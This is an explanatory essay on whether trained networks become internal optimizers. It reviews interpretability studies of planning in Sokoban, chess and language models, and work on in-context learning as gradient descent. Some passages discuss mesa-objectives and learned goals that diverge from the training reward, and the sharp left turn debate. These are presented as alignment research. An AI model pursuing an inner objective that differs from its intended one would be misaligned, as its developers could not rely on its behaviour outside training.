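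Dennett describes an experiment in which a researcher played recordings of running water to beavers through loudspeakers, and the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Near a leaking dam, the same response would help stop the leak. An animal that worked out which action would leave it the most descendants would have had no reason to cover a loudspeaker.

The argument also applies to animals that plan. A hungry rat may compare routes by whether they lead to food, but it does not compare them by how many offspring it will have. Reproductive success is the base objective, and food is closer to a mesa-objective.

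### When planning beats habit

Planning takes time and energy, so natural selection should favour it only where it improves an animal's chances enough to make up for this. According to *A short natural history of mental time travels*, most things a fish can see are within striking range, which favours very fast escape reflexes. Vertebrates began to move onto land about 380 million years ago, where they could see roughly 100 times as far as in water. Mugan and MacIver used simulations to test whether seeing farther and living in more complex terrain make planning more useful.

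In their simulations, a prey animal had to cross a grid of 15 by 15 squares to reach safety, which took at least 14 moves. The predator moved 1.5 times as fast on average. It chased the prey on 75% of its turns and moved randomly on the rest. The prey used one of two methods:

- **Planning** used Monte Carlo tree search, the method in AlphaGo Zero, to simulate up to 5,000 future states before every move. With four possible directions, looking six moves ahead already means 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences.
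- **Habit** chose a complete path that had previously led to safety, favouring those with the best record. The prey then followed the path to the end, wherever the predator went.

The first simulation, like open water, had no obstacles, and the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Seeing farther improved survival and increased the benefit of simulating more states, but average survival stayed below about 10%. Most successful paths followed the edges of the grid. Prey acting on habit could reuse these paths, and they did about as well as prey that planned at every visual range.

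The second simulation added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight. Mugan and MacIver measured the clutter by its entropy, which here depends only on the share *p* of squares that are blocked:

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

They generated 20 landscapes at each of ten levels, from 0 to 0.9. The percentages in the table follow from the formula:

| Clutter (entropy) | Squares blocked | Successful paths | Planning compared with habit |
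|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 | 0–5% | Similar, mostly along edges | No significant difference |
| 0.4–0.6 | About 8–15% | Varied, with hiding and diversions | Planning clearly better |
| 0.7–0.9 | About 19–32% | Similar, with few ways through | No significant difference |

Survival was highest in landscapes with medium clutter, which mixed open and closed areas as savannas do, though planners there still averaged below about 45%. Long sight also mattered. In the landscapes with the most varied paths, planners that could see only one, three or five squares ahead did no better than habit-followers with unrestricted sight.

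The comparison probably overstates the advantage of looking ahead. The habit-follower ignored the predator once it had chosen a path, whereas a trained policy network could respond to the predator's position at every step without simulating the future. So the planner could have won partly because it reacted to new information. The experiment shows that a fixed routine fails in patchy terrain, but not that a good set of reactions would.

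The planner also had a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator, and Mugan and MacIver acknowledge that its method is not biologically realistic. They compared ready-made strategies and did not simulate evolution. Reptiles are a further complication because many have good eyesight and live on land, yet there is less evidence that they plan. The researchers suggest that planning may also require the larger, warmer and faster brains of mammals and birds.

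An animal can benefit from planning even if it relies mostly on habit. In Mugan and MacIver (2019), *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments*, a simulated prey followed habits in poorly connected areas and began planning when it was about to enter a well-connected, exposed one. It relied on habit 75–85% of the time, yet its survival rate was only 9% lower than with constant planning. It switched to planning in places that resemble the junctions where rats pause.

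### How far evolution resembles gradient descent

Evolution and gradient descent both work through small changes that improve results, so neither can easily build a mechanism that becomes useful only when it is complete. This similarity makes evolution relevant, but the two processes store their solutions in very different ways.

Gradient descent adjusts each weight directly, but evolution changes a genome, which guides the growth of a brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits at two bits per letter. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so storing even one bit per connection would take more than 10,000 times the genome's capacity.

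Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that the genome must contain a compressed description of the brain's wiring, a limit he calls the "genomic bottleneck". He argues that most animal behaviour is innate and that inherited wiring lets animals learn so quickly, although such a small genome might be expected to specify mainly rules for learning. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes evolution as an outer loop around each animal's learning. The genome is a narrow channel between the two, which favours simple circuits that an animal can reuse and adapt.

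The bottleneck might make evolution more likely than gradient descent to produce planners, because a genome has less room for separate responses to different situations. But compression can also produce reusable reflexes, and the bottleneck is much less severe for small animals. The genome of *C. elegans* holds about 200 million bits, while its 302 neurons have only 91,204 possible one-way connections, including those from a neuron to itself.

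Evolution and gradient descent also differ in how much earlier learning they preserve. Some writers on AI risk expect a *sharp left turn*, in which training produces an inner process that gains abilities much faster than gradient descent can add them. They often argue that evolution did something similar when it produced humans. Pope (2023) rejects this comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. On his account, animals learn a great deal during their lives but lose it all when they die, and natural selection only slightly changes the traits that the next generation inherits. Human abilities grew rapidly once culture let people keep what earlier generations had learned. A network in training does not have the same bottleneck, because each update starts from the weights that previous updates produced.

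*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that part of Pope's post is misleading about evolutionary history. Other species can also pass on some of what they learn. For example, Dennett notes that only some groups of chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, and compares this to differences between cultures. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to excluding evolution as evidence altogether, arguing that the same standard would rule out most other arguments from comparable cases.

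The difference Pope identifies weakens predictions that an AI's abilities will grow as suddenly as human abilities did. It doesn't undermine the more modest argument that selection on results can produce a planner, since a rat's ability to consider routes doesn't depend on culture. Evolution produced both *E. coli* and rats, so selecting for results neither guarantees nor prevents an internal search.

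Evolution does not show how likely gradient descent is to produce reflexes or planning. Counting the species that plan would not give a probability, because related species inherit many abilities from a common ancestor. Counting the times planning evolved independently would be better evidence. Mammals and birds may have evolved it separately, and Mugan and MacIver consider jumping spiders and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, the invertebrates with the best evidence of planning. If all four groups plan, planning has probably evolved more than once. But its frequency among animals would still depend on their habitats, bodies and genomes, which a neural network in training does not share.

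## Have trained networks been found to search internally?

Researchers have looked for internal search in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, in a chess network and in language models. For a network to search, three things have to be true of it:

1. It represents a future step.
2. It compares that step with alternatives.
3. The comparison decides what it outputs.

The game-tree program for tic-tac-toe meets all three conditions, whereas a train driver who knows the next station meets only the first.

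Most of the evidence comes from probes and interventions. A *probe* is a small separate model that researchers train to predict something, such as a later move, from a network's *activations*, the numbers its layers produce as it runs. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. In an *intervention*, researchers change some activations and see whether the output changes.

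### A Sokoban network trained without a model

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and makes the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. An agent receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

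In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers stores a list of 32 numbers for every square, and the numbers at the same place in every list form a *channel*. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps its memory between moves. Its training was model-free, but it rivalled MuZero at Sokoban, and it solved more levels when given extra computing time before its first move. This looked like planning, but a large set of learned rules of thumb might have had the same effect.

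In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a trained DRC agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They first trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own path. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square, yet it did far better than a similar probe that received the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

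The routes developed over several rounds of computation. Often several grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, an obvious but blocked route appeared first and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes matched its later behaviour more and more closely.

To test whether the agent acts on these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the agent's memory so that it marked the short route as unused and the long route as the one to start on. When they made this change in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size produced these results in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels.

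This is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a better route replaced a poor one. The interventions do not test this, because they imposed a route on the agent instead of letting it choose one.

### How the network builds and discards routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the selection process from the weights of another DRC network. They didn't need probes to find its plans, because individual channels stored them directly. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store parts of a route. The network builds its routes as follows:

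1. It marks possible first pushes near the boxes and possible last pushes near the targets.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Straight extensions are stronger than turns, so a route usually turns only when something blocks it.
3. It puts negative numbers at walls and other obstacles. The weights that extend a route also carry these numbers back along it, which weakens the blocked part and lets another route develop.
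4. Where two routes need different pushes from the same square, each direction suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

In one test level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes appeared with similar strength, and within two steps the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

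The researchers tested the pruning in a level where a route growing back from the target ran into a wall. When they forced the negative numbers to be positive, the network kept the blocked route and tried to connect it to the box through the wall. Across many levels, the same change prevented pruning in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in channels for moves within about ten steps, where negative numbers also serve other purposes.

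The researchers measured how much the network relies on stored plans by erasing what certain channels had carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute whatever the current board showed.

| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 route channels | 57.6% |
| 37 route channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Erasing more channels might do more damage regardless of what they store, so the fairest comparison is between the two groups of 37 channels. Erasing the route channels still did about four times as much damage.

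Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers repair a failure. The network had trained on small boards, and on much larger ones its routes faded before they connected. The researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2, which let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide. Previously, it had failed on levels wider than 15 squares. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar route channels and extension weights, and most showed the same competition between directions.

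Taufeeque and colleagues' explanation is incomplete because they could not interpret 21 of the channels and do not know how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. But they did find all three parts of a search: the network represents future pushes, alternative routes compete, and the agent follows the winning route.

### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Other researchers had already used the term "mesa-optimizer" for transformers that appear to run a learning algorithm on examples in their prompt, but Taufeeque and colleagues do not consider that agentic.

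The definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* requires both a search and an explicit objective. The Sokoban network meets the first requirement because it varies routes at run time, before and between moves. It less clearly has an explicit objective. Reaching a target strengthens a route and hitting an obstacle weakens it, so the strength of the activations works as a score. But the same activations also represent the route, and the network has no separate part that evaluates finished routes, like the scoring rule in the tic-tac-toe program.

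The network is a small mesa-optimizer if a score built into its plan counts as an explicit objective, but not if the objective must be a separate part of the network. Counting the score seems reasonable because researchers can locate and change it. When they made a wall count in a route's favour, the network's plan changed to match. A more demanding test would change what counts as success, for example by making the network plan to push boxes onto some other kind of square.

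Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the network's learned values differ from its training reward. The reward includes a penalty of 0.1 per step, but the strength of a route does not depend on its length. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect first. To show this, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one was missing two, it chose the short one.

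The experiment clearly shows how the network chooses, but it is weaker evidence that the network has a different goal. Breadth-first search, a standard way to find the shortest path, also extends every route at the same rate and stops when one reaches the destination. It ordinarily finds the shortest path without needing to store a cost for each step, but it too could return a longer path if someone gave that path a head start. The network also has a separate output that estimates future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think this output probably accounts for length by counting the squares in the planned routes.

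### Look-ahead in a chess network

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero learned from the results of tree searches, but it can choose a move in a single forward pass. Each of its 15 layers keeps separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares, so researchers can look for information about a future move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a chess network using about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not. Each puzzle has one winning line, which begins with the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. A probe predicted that second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

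To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece. They ran the network on the changed position, took the activations for one square, and copied them into a run on the original position. When they did this for the landing square of the player's next move, the network gave the correct first move a much lower probability. The average effect in one of the later layers was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Most other squares had far less influence.

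They also found part of the path the information takes. In transformers, *attention heads* move information between positions, which here are squares. One head in a late layer often carries information from the square where the player's second move will land to the square where the first will land. Blocking this connection usually had a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads move information between squares according to how a particular piece moves. When the researchers stopped these heads from carrying information out of the second move's landing square, the correct first move became much less likely in 60% of the puzzles tested.

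So the network represents a future move and uses it to choose its current move. But Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, a process they note might be called search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for evidence that a network compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles with two good lines. The network gave each line's first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the activations for one line's first move made the network favour the other line, as would happen in any system that chooses between two moves. Disrupting only the activations for a later move in one line often had the same effect, which is stronger evidence of a comparison between lines.

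If the score for each first move depends on where that move leads, choosing the highest score is a simple search. Cruz's results suggest that the scores do depend on this, but he could not rule out that the network matches sophisticated patterns without working out consequences. He also found information in the network about the seventh move of a line, counting both players' moves, though his probes were much less accurate that far ahead.

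### Winning moves that the network discards

Even when a network looks ahead correctly, the result may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each layer. The paper collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer had found the winning move but the network finally chose a different one. In 87.3% of these "forgotten" puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Almost half of the winning lines ended in checkmate.

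An earlier layer may simply have guessed the right move in the forgotten puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on them and found similar signs of look-ahead. A probe could still predict the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Blocking the same attention connection made the winning move even less likely. The network also has an output that estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles this output favored the player more after the winning move than after the move the network chose.

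The researchers noticed that the later layers increasingly favour safe moves. To test whether this caused the errors, they altered the activations just before the last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made the network solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than recover answers the network had already found. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, and a network that gives less weight to safety will find more of them.

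When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so training on those positions would have pushed the network towards the right move. They suggest that the errors arise because the network learned a preference for safety that works in most games and applied it to rare positions where it fails. The last layer is still useful overall, because the network's rating falls from 2,268 to 1,670 without it.

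### Planned rhymes in language models

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so if it plans a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it, the plan has to be in its activations. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known evidence, a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

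At the line break before the second line, the researchers found activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The planned word therefore influenced both the ending and the words leading up to it. In a test on 25 poems, they inserted activity for an unrelated word, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

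*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* counts a model's representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model to write that word and also causes earlier words that prepare for it. Decoding the future word from the model's activations isn't enough, because a probe could predict the next several outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that model would not need a plan.

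The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 met this standard in a simple task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to write "an" before "accountant". Suppressing the activity related to "accountant" made the model less likely to write "an".

The results for rhymes were mostly negative. Changing the rhyme sound at the end of the first line made the larger Qwen-3 models use the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the words before the rhyme did not fit the new sound any better than the original words did. The models generally started the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme sound near the end.

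Maar and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights and came to a more positive conclusion. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines with two rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and added it at the end of the first line. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the normal rhyme had before. The words leading to it also changed. One model replaced "where true joy will sing" with "bathed in a golden light".

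Maar and colleagues also tested whether models write ordinary second lines to lead up to their rhymes. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. In every model, the new word had the original rhyme more often than by chance. They therefore call this kind of planning universal.

Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, improvised on the poem task where Haiku had planned. On programming problems, Gemma sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar tasks.

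Different tests may explain part of the disagreement. A model that prepares only the last few words, such as "in the night", can make its rhyme easier to guess without planning the whole line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found some activity of this kind, especially in larger models. This could explain both Maar's better-than-chance results and why the Qwen-3 experiments found little planning further ahead.

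Planning may be more common in larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets and found that information about the coming rhyme was more distinct at the line break in larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The paper calls this information "planning-compatible" because a probe cannot show that the model uses it.

The Haiku experiments show that a language model can represent a future word and use it to choose the words before it, but not that the model considered several possible lines and kept the best. Haiku had two candidate rhymes active at once, but it could have ranked them by how well each word fitted the first line, without working out the line each would require. Writing towards a chosen word is closer to what Demski calls control, which does not require a search.

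## Is learning from a prompt a form of optimization?

If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, a language model will usually supply the translation, even if the prompt never names the task. This is *in-context learning*: a model gets better at a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. (Changing the weights during use is a separate technique.)

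Since the weights do not change, any learning must happen in the activations. One explanation is that the forward pass runs a small training procedure, with the prompt's examples as training data. A few lines of algebra show that this is possible for a simplified kind of transformer.

### One layer of attention as one gradient step

Suppose a prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), each an input x followed by the right answer y, and then asks for the answer at x = 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the answer is 6. A program could learn the rule by fitting a single weight w with gradient descent, using half the sum of the squared errors as its loss:

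L(w) = ½ Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²

The slope of this loss is −Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)·xᵢ. At w = 0 it is −Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

w·x = η Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x)

A *linear attention* layer can compute the same sum. An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each other position, and uses the scores to weight the *values* it collects from those positions. Let the query be the new input, the keys the example inputs and the values the example answers. The layer then multiplies each answer by the product of the two inputs and adds up the results, with η as a constant in its weights. For x = 3 the scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so with η = 0.1 the output is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3.0. Gradient descent gives the same number after one step:

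| Steps | w | Errors left on the two examples | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

The second step needs a second layer. While the first layer computes its prediction, it also replaces each example's answer with the error that remains, so 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The second layer does the same calculation on these errors and gets 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5.

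This construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), which proves it for inputs and answers with any number of dimensions. The paper averages the errors instead of adding them, which only changes the scale of η. The larger simplification is linear attention, since standard transformers first apply a *softmax*, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With the same keys and values, a softmax layer would return a weighted average of 2 and 4, about 3.9, and no such average can reach 6.

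### What small trained transformers learn

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them, so Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, most of them with ten examples and each with its own random rule. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights did not worsen performance. The layer and the gradient step also did equally badly on inputs outside the training range. Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent that took one step per layer, and behaved like a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to speed up the descent.

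Standard transformers gave a more varied picture. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared the predictions of trained networks with those of textbook methods:

| Layers | Closest method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though the match was poor |
| 2–4 | Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) |
| 8 or more | Exact least squares |

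Least squares can be solved exactly without repeated steps. In the example above, dividing Σ yᵢxᵢ = 10 by Σ xᵢ² = 5 gives w = 2, which predicts 6. Probes suggested that the networks do something similar. The probes could read the equivalent of Σ yᵢxᵢ from about the seventh layer, but the fitted weights only from about the twelfth. Calculating the weights by division would produce the two quantities in the same order.

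Both groups had trained their networks on regression problems, so the networks had to learn from examples to do well. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues later trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence (*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023). In the simplest version, each sequence had its own random linear rule that turned each observation into the next. The first layer learned to attach each observation to the one before it, forming pairs of inputs and answers. Later layers behaved as if they were fitting a linear model to those pairs. As sequences got longer, a seven-layer transformer's errors fell almost exactly as they did for seven steps of an optimization algorithm that the researchers had worked out in advance. They had tuned that algorithm for accuracy, without trying to make it resemble the network. They called the learned procedure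 a mesa-optimizer because it came from training and nobody had built it in.

The same networks could then solve ordinary regression problems without further training, but not optimally. The learned first layer pairs every item with the next, which suits the training sequences but not a list of separate examples. If the prompt above is written as 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, the layer forms the real pairs 1→2 and 2→4 but also the accidental pairs 2→2 and 4→3. The best fit to all four has w = 26/25 = 1.04 and predicts 3.12 instead of 6. Adjusting a separator token between the examples reduced the problem considerably. This is a harmless instance of what Hubinger and colleagues warned about, an inner objective that matches the training task but differs from the intended objective elsewhere.

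### The dispute about language models

Large language models train on ordinary text, not on sequences generated by linear rules. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued that the earlier results show some transformer weights can implement gradient descent, but leave open whether the weights of real language models do. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the 2022 construction needs key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, while the real matrices have far fewer zeros.

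The researchers also compared the model's behaviour after prompting and after fine-tuning. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, because it adds up their gradients. When the researchers gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed considerably, and by more than when they fine-tuned it on the examples with versions of gradient descent that can depend on order. They also compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting with those after fine-tuning on the same examples. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts that differed only in the order of the examples.

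The order test is good evidence against an exact match with batch gradient descent, but weaker evidence against something similar, because a network that reads from left to right may have to update its fit as examples arrive. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, that restriction leads to a form of gradient descent that handles examples in sequence and may never reach the best fit. The fine-tuning test is also incomplete, because Shen and colleagues fine-tuned either the whole model or one set of weights in a single layer, and they acknowledge that they could not check every part of the network where a small internal predictor might be. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis", and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still describes the idea of one gradient step per layer as debated.

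Newer comparisons also find differences between prompting and fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information through prompts and through fine-tuning, and found that prompting could generalize more flexibly. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on artificial languages with exact grammar rules, fine-tuning did better on strings like the training examples and the two methods did equally well on other strings. These results count against treating a prompt as a hidden round of fine-tuning. A model could still fit a small predictor in its activations, which need not behave like a change to billions of weights.

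Given numerical examples in a prompt, language models predict new values as if they were fitting a function to the examples. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models on up to 49 examples from random functions. The models' errors approached those of Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that was set up in this test for the kind of function used, and were well below the errors expected from copying the answer of the nearest example. This rules out simple copying but does not identify the method the models use, because many algorithms make similar predictions.

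### An identity that proves less than it seems to

In a transformer block, an attention layer passes its output to a small ordinary network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that running the block with a prompt gives exactly the same output as running it without the prompt and with slightly different weights in that network. For example, suppose the attention output is 3 without the prompt and 4.5 with it, and the next weight is 2. With the prompt, the result is 2 × 4.5 = 9. Without the prompt, a weight of 3 gives the same result, 3 × 3 = 9, so the prompt has the same effect as increasing the weight by 1.

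Adding the prompt one token at a time gives a series of these imaginary weight changes, and Dherin and colleagues show that each can be written as a gradient step. But they note that any series of additions can be written this way if one chooses a suitable loss for each. The identity holds for any prompt, even one without examples, and even for a network with random weights, so it cannot show that a model is optimizing. That would require a loss that measures something about the task, such as the errors on the prompt's examples, and they derive such a loss only for linear attention with specially chosen weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity but leaves its application to models trained on language for later work.

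### Learning by counting or recognition

Some in-context learning needs no gradient steps. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences drawn from ten states, where the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. A table of these chances defines a *Markov chain*, and the researchers varied the number of chains in the training data.

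When trained on many chains, the network learned to count how often each state had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, and to predict the next state in proportion. If A had led to B three times and to C once, it gave B a probability of about 75%. This also worked on chains that weren't in the training data. When trained on few chains, the network stored them all in its weights and used the sequence to identify which chain had produced it, so it failed on new chains. With an intermediate number of chains, it first learned to count, then switched to memorizing as training continued.

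Neither mechanism is a search. Counting gives the best estimate directly. The recognition circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced compresses the sequence into a summary and uses this to retrieve the right probabilities, although recognition could in principle work by scoring every stored chain against the sequence. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also holds that models learn different strategies under different conditions, and explains each as the best adaptation to the training data within the model's computational limits. Evidence of gradient descent in one network therefore doesn't reliably show how another learns from its prompt.

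### Agents with a learned learning rule

The frozen two-action policy kept choosing A after someone swapped the rewards. A network with equally frozen weights can adapt if it has a memory and its input includes its last action and reward. Even the rule "repeat an action that was rewarded, otherwise switch" would work, since the agent would miss the reward once and then choose B.

In 2016, *RL²* and *Learning to reinforcement learn* trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, to learn in this way. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the weights over many related tasks. Within each task, the network could improve only by using its memory of its own actions and rewards. Training therefore produced weights that contained a learning rule no programmer had written.

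*Algorithm Distillation*, which Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, produces such a rule by imitation. As *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) describes it, the method has three stages:

1. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns many separate tasks, and the researchers record its whole history on each, from the early failures to the later successes.
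2. A sequence model, such as a transformer, learns to predict each action from the history before it. Because the recorded actions improve over time, accurate prediction requires the model to reproduce the improvement.
3. With its weights frozen, the model acts in a new task, and its own actions and rewards become the history from which it predicts its next action.

The rule works only on what is still in the model's context. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) points out that practical versions drop the oldest interactions once the context is full, which can lead to inconsistent or poor decisions when early experience matters. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) recommends keeping the moments in training histories that show when old experience has stopped being valid. A model trained without any changes in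 payoffs might not learn to respond to them.

### Fitting a predictor and choosing an action

| Case | What is varied | What scores the variants | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the transformer | Its weights | Prediction errors on many sequences | Before use |
| Repeated gradient steps in attention layers | A small predictor in the activations | Squared error on the prompt's examples | During a forward pass |
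| Counting, or least squares by formula | Nothing | Nothing | – |
| Agent with a learned learning rule | Actions | Reward | From one attempt to the next |

A single gradient step is a borderline case of optimization, because the attention layer multiplies and adds once, without computing the loss or comparing two values of w. A transformer with several layers is a stronger case, because its activations contain the remaining errors and each layer reduces them, much as Flint's program improved its estimate of a square root. The small transformers that work this way are optimizing systems when they run, and "mesa-optimizer" is a fair name for them.

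But these transformers optimize a predictor. The score depends only on examples already in the prompt, so influencing which examples come next can't improve it. A system could also make fewer errors by steering people towards easily predictable questions, but it would have to compare its possible outputs by their effects, and fitting w involves no such comparison. In Skalse's terms, the model solves a problem without steering the world. Taufeeque and colleagues made a similar distinction when they declined to call these transformers agentic.

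Agents with a learned learning rule do steer, since their actions change what happens to them and their rewards change what they do next. Like Dennett's Skinnerian creatures, they search by trying actions in the world. Each action may still be a reflex, so an agent could get steadily better at a new game without ever comparing possible moves before making one.

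## Do models that reason step by step optimize when they run?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how far it can search in one forward pass. But a language model that writes out its reasoning may run thousands of passes for one answer. Each pass applies the same weights to the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. A simple program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The text therefore serves as memory, carrying information from earlier passes to later ones.

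The number game Countdown shows how this allows a search. A player combines given numbers by arithmetic, using each number once, to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through the target 10 with the numbers 2, 3 and 5:

1. Multiply 2 by 5, which leaves 3 and 10. Their sum is 13 and their difference is 7, so go back.
2. Multiply 2 by 3, which leaves 5 and 6. Their sum is 11 and their difference is 1, so go back.
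3. Add 2 and 3, which leaves 5 and 5. Their sum is 10, so stop.

Each pass only has to help with a small sum, compare a result with the target, or copy an earlier line, so no single step requires looking ahead. Together the steps vary the combinations, score each by whether it equals the target, and keep the one that does. Longer games need only more text. A game with four numbers has 24 possible first steps (six pairs and four operations), then 12, then 4, which gives the 1,152 paths that *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts.

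A fixed network can take part in a search. Engineers can write the search into code around the model or train the model on examples of searching. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can also produce similar behaviour.

### Search in the surrounding code

In *best-of-n sampling*, a program runs the model n times on the same problem and keeps the answer that a checker scores highest. The attempts differ because the program picks each token partly at random. If one attempt succeeds 10% of the time and the checker is perfect, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

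| Attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
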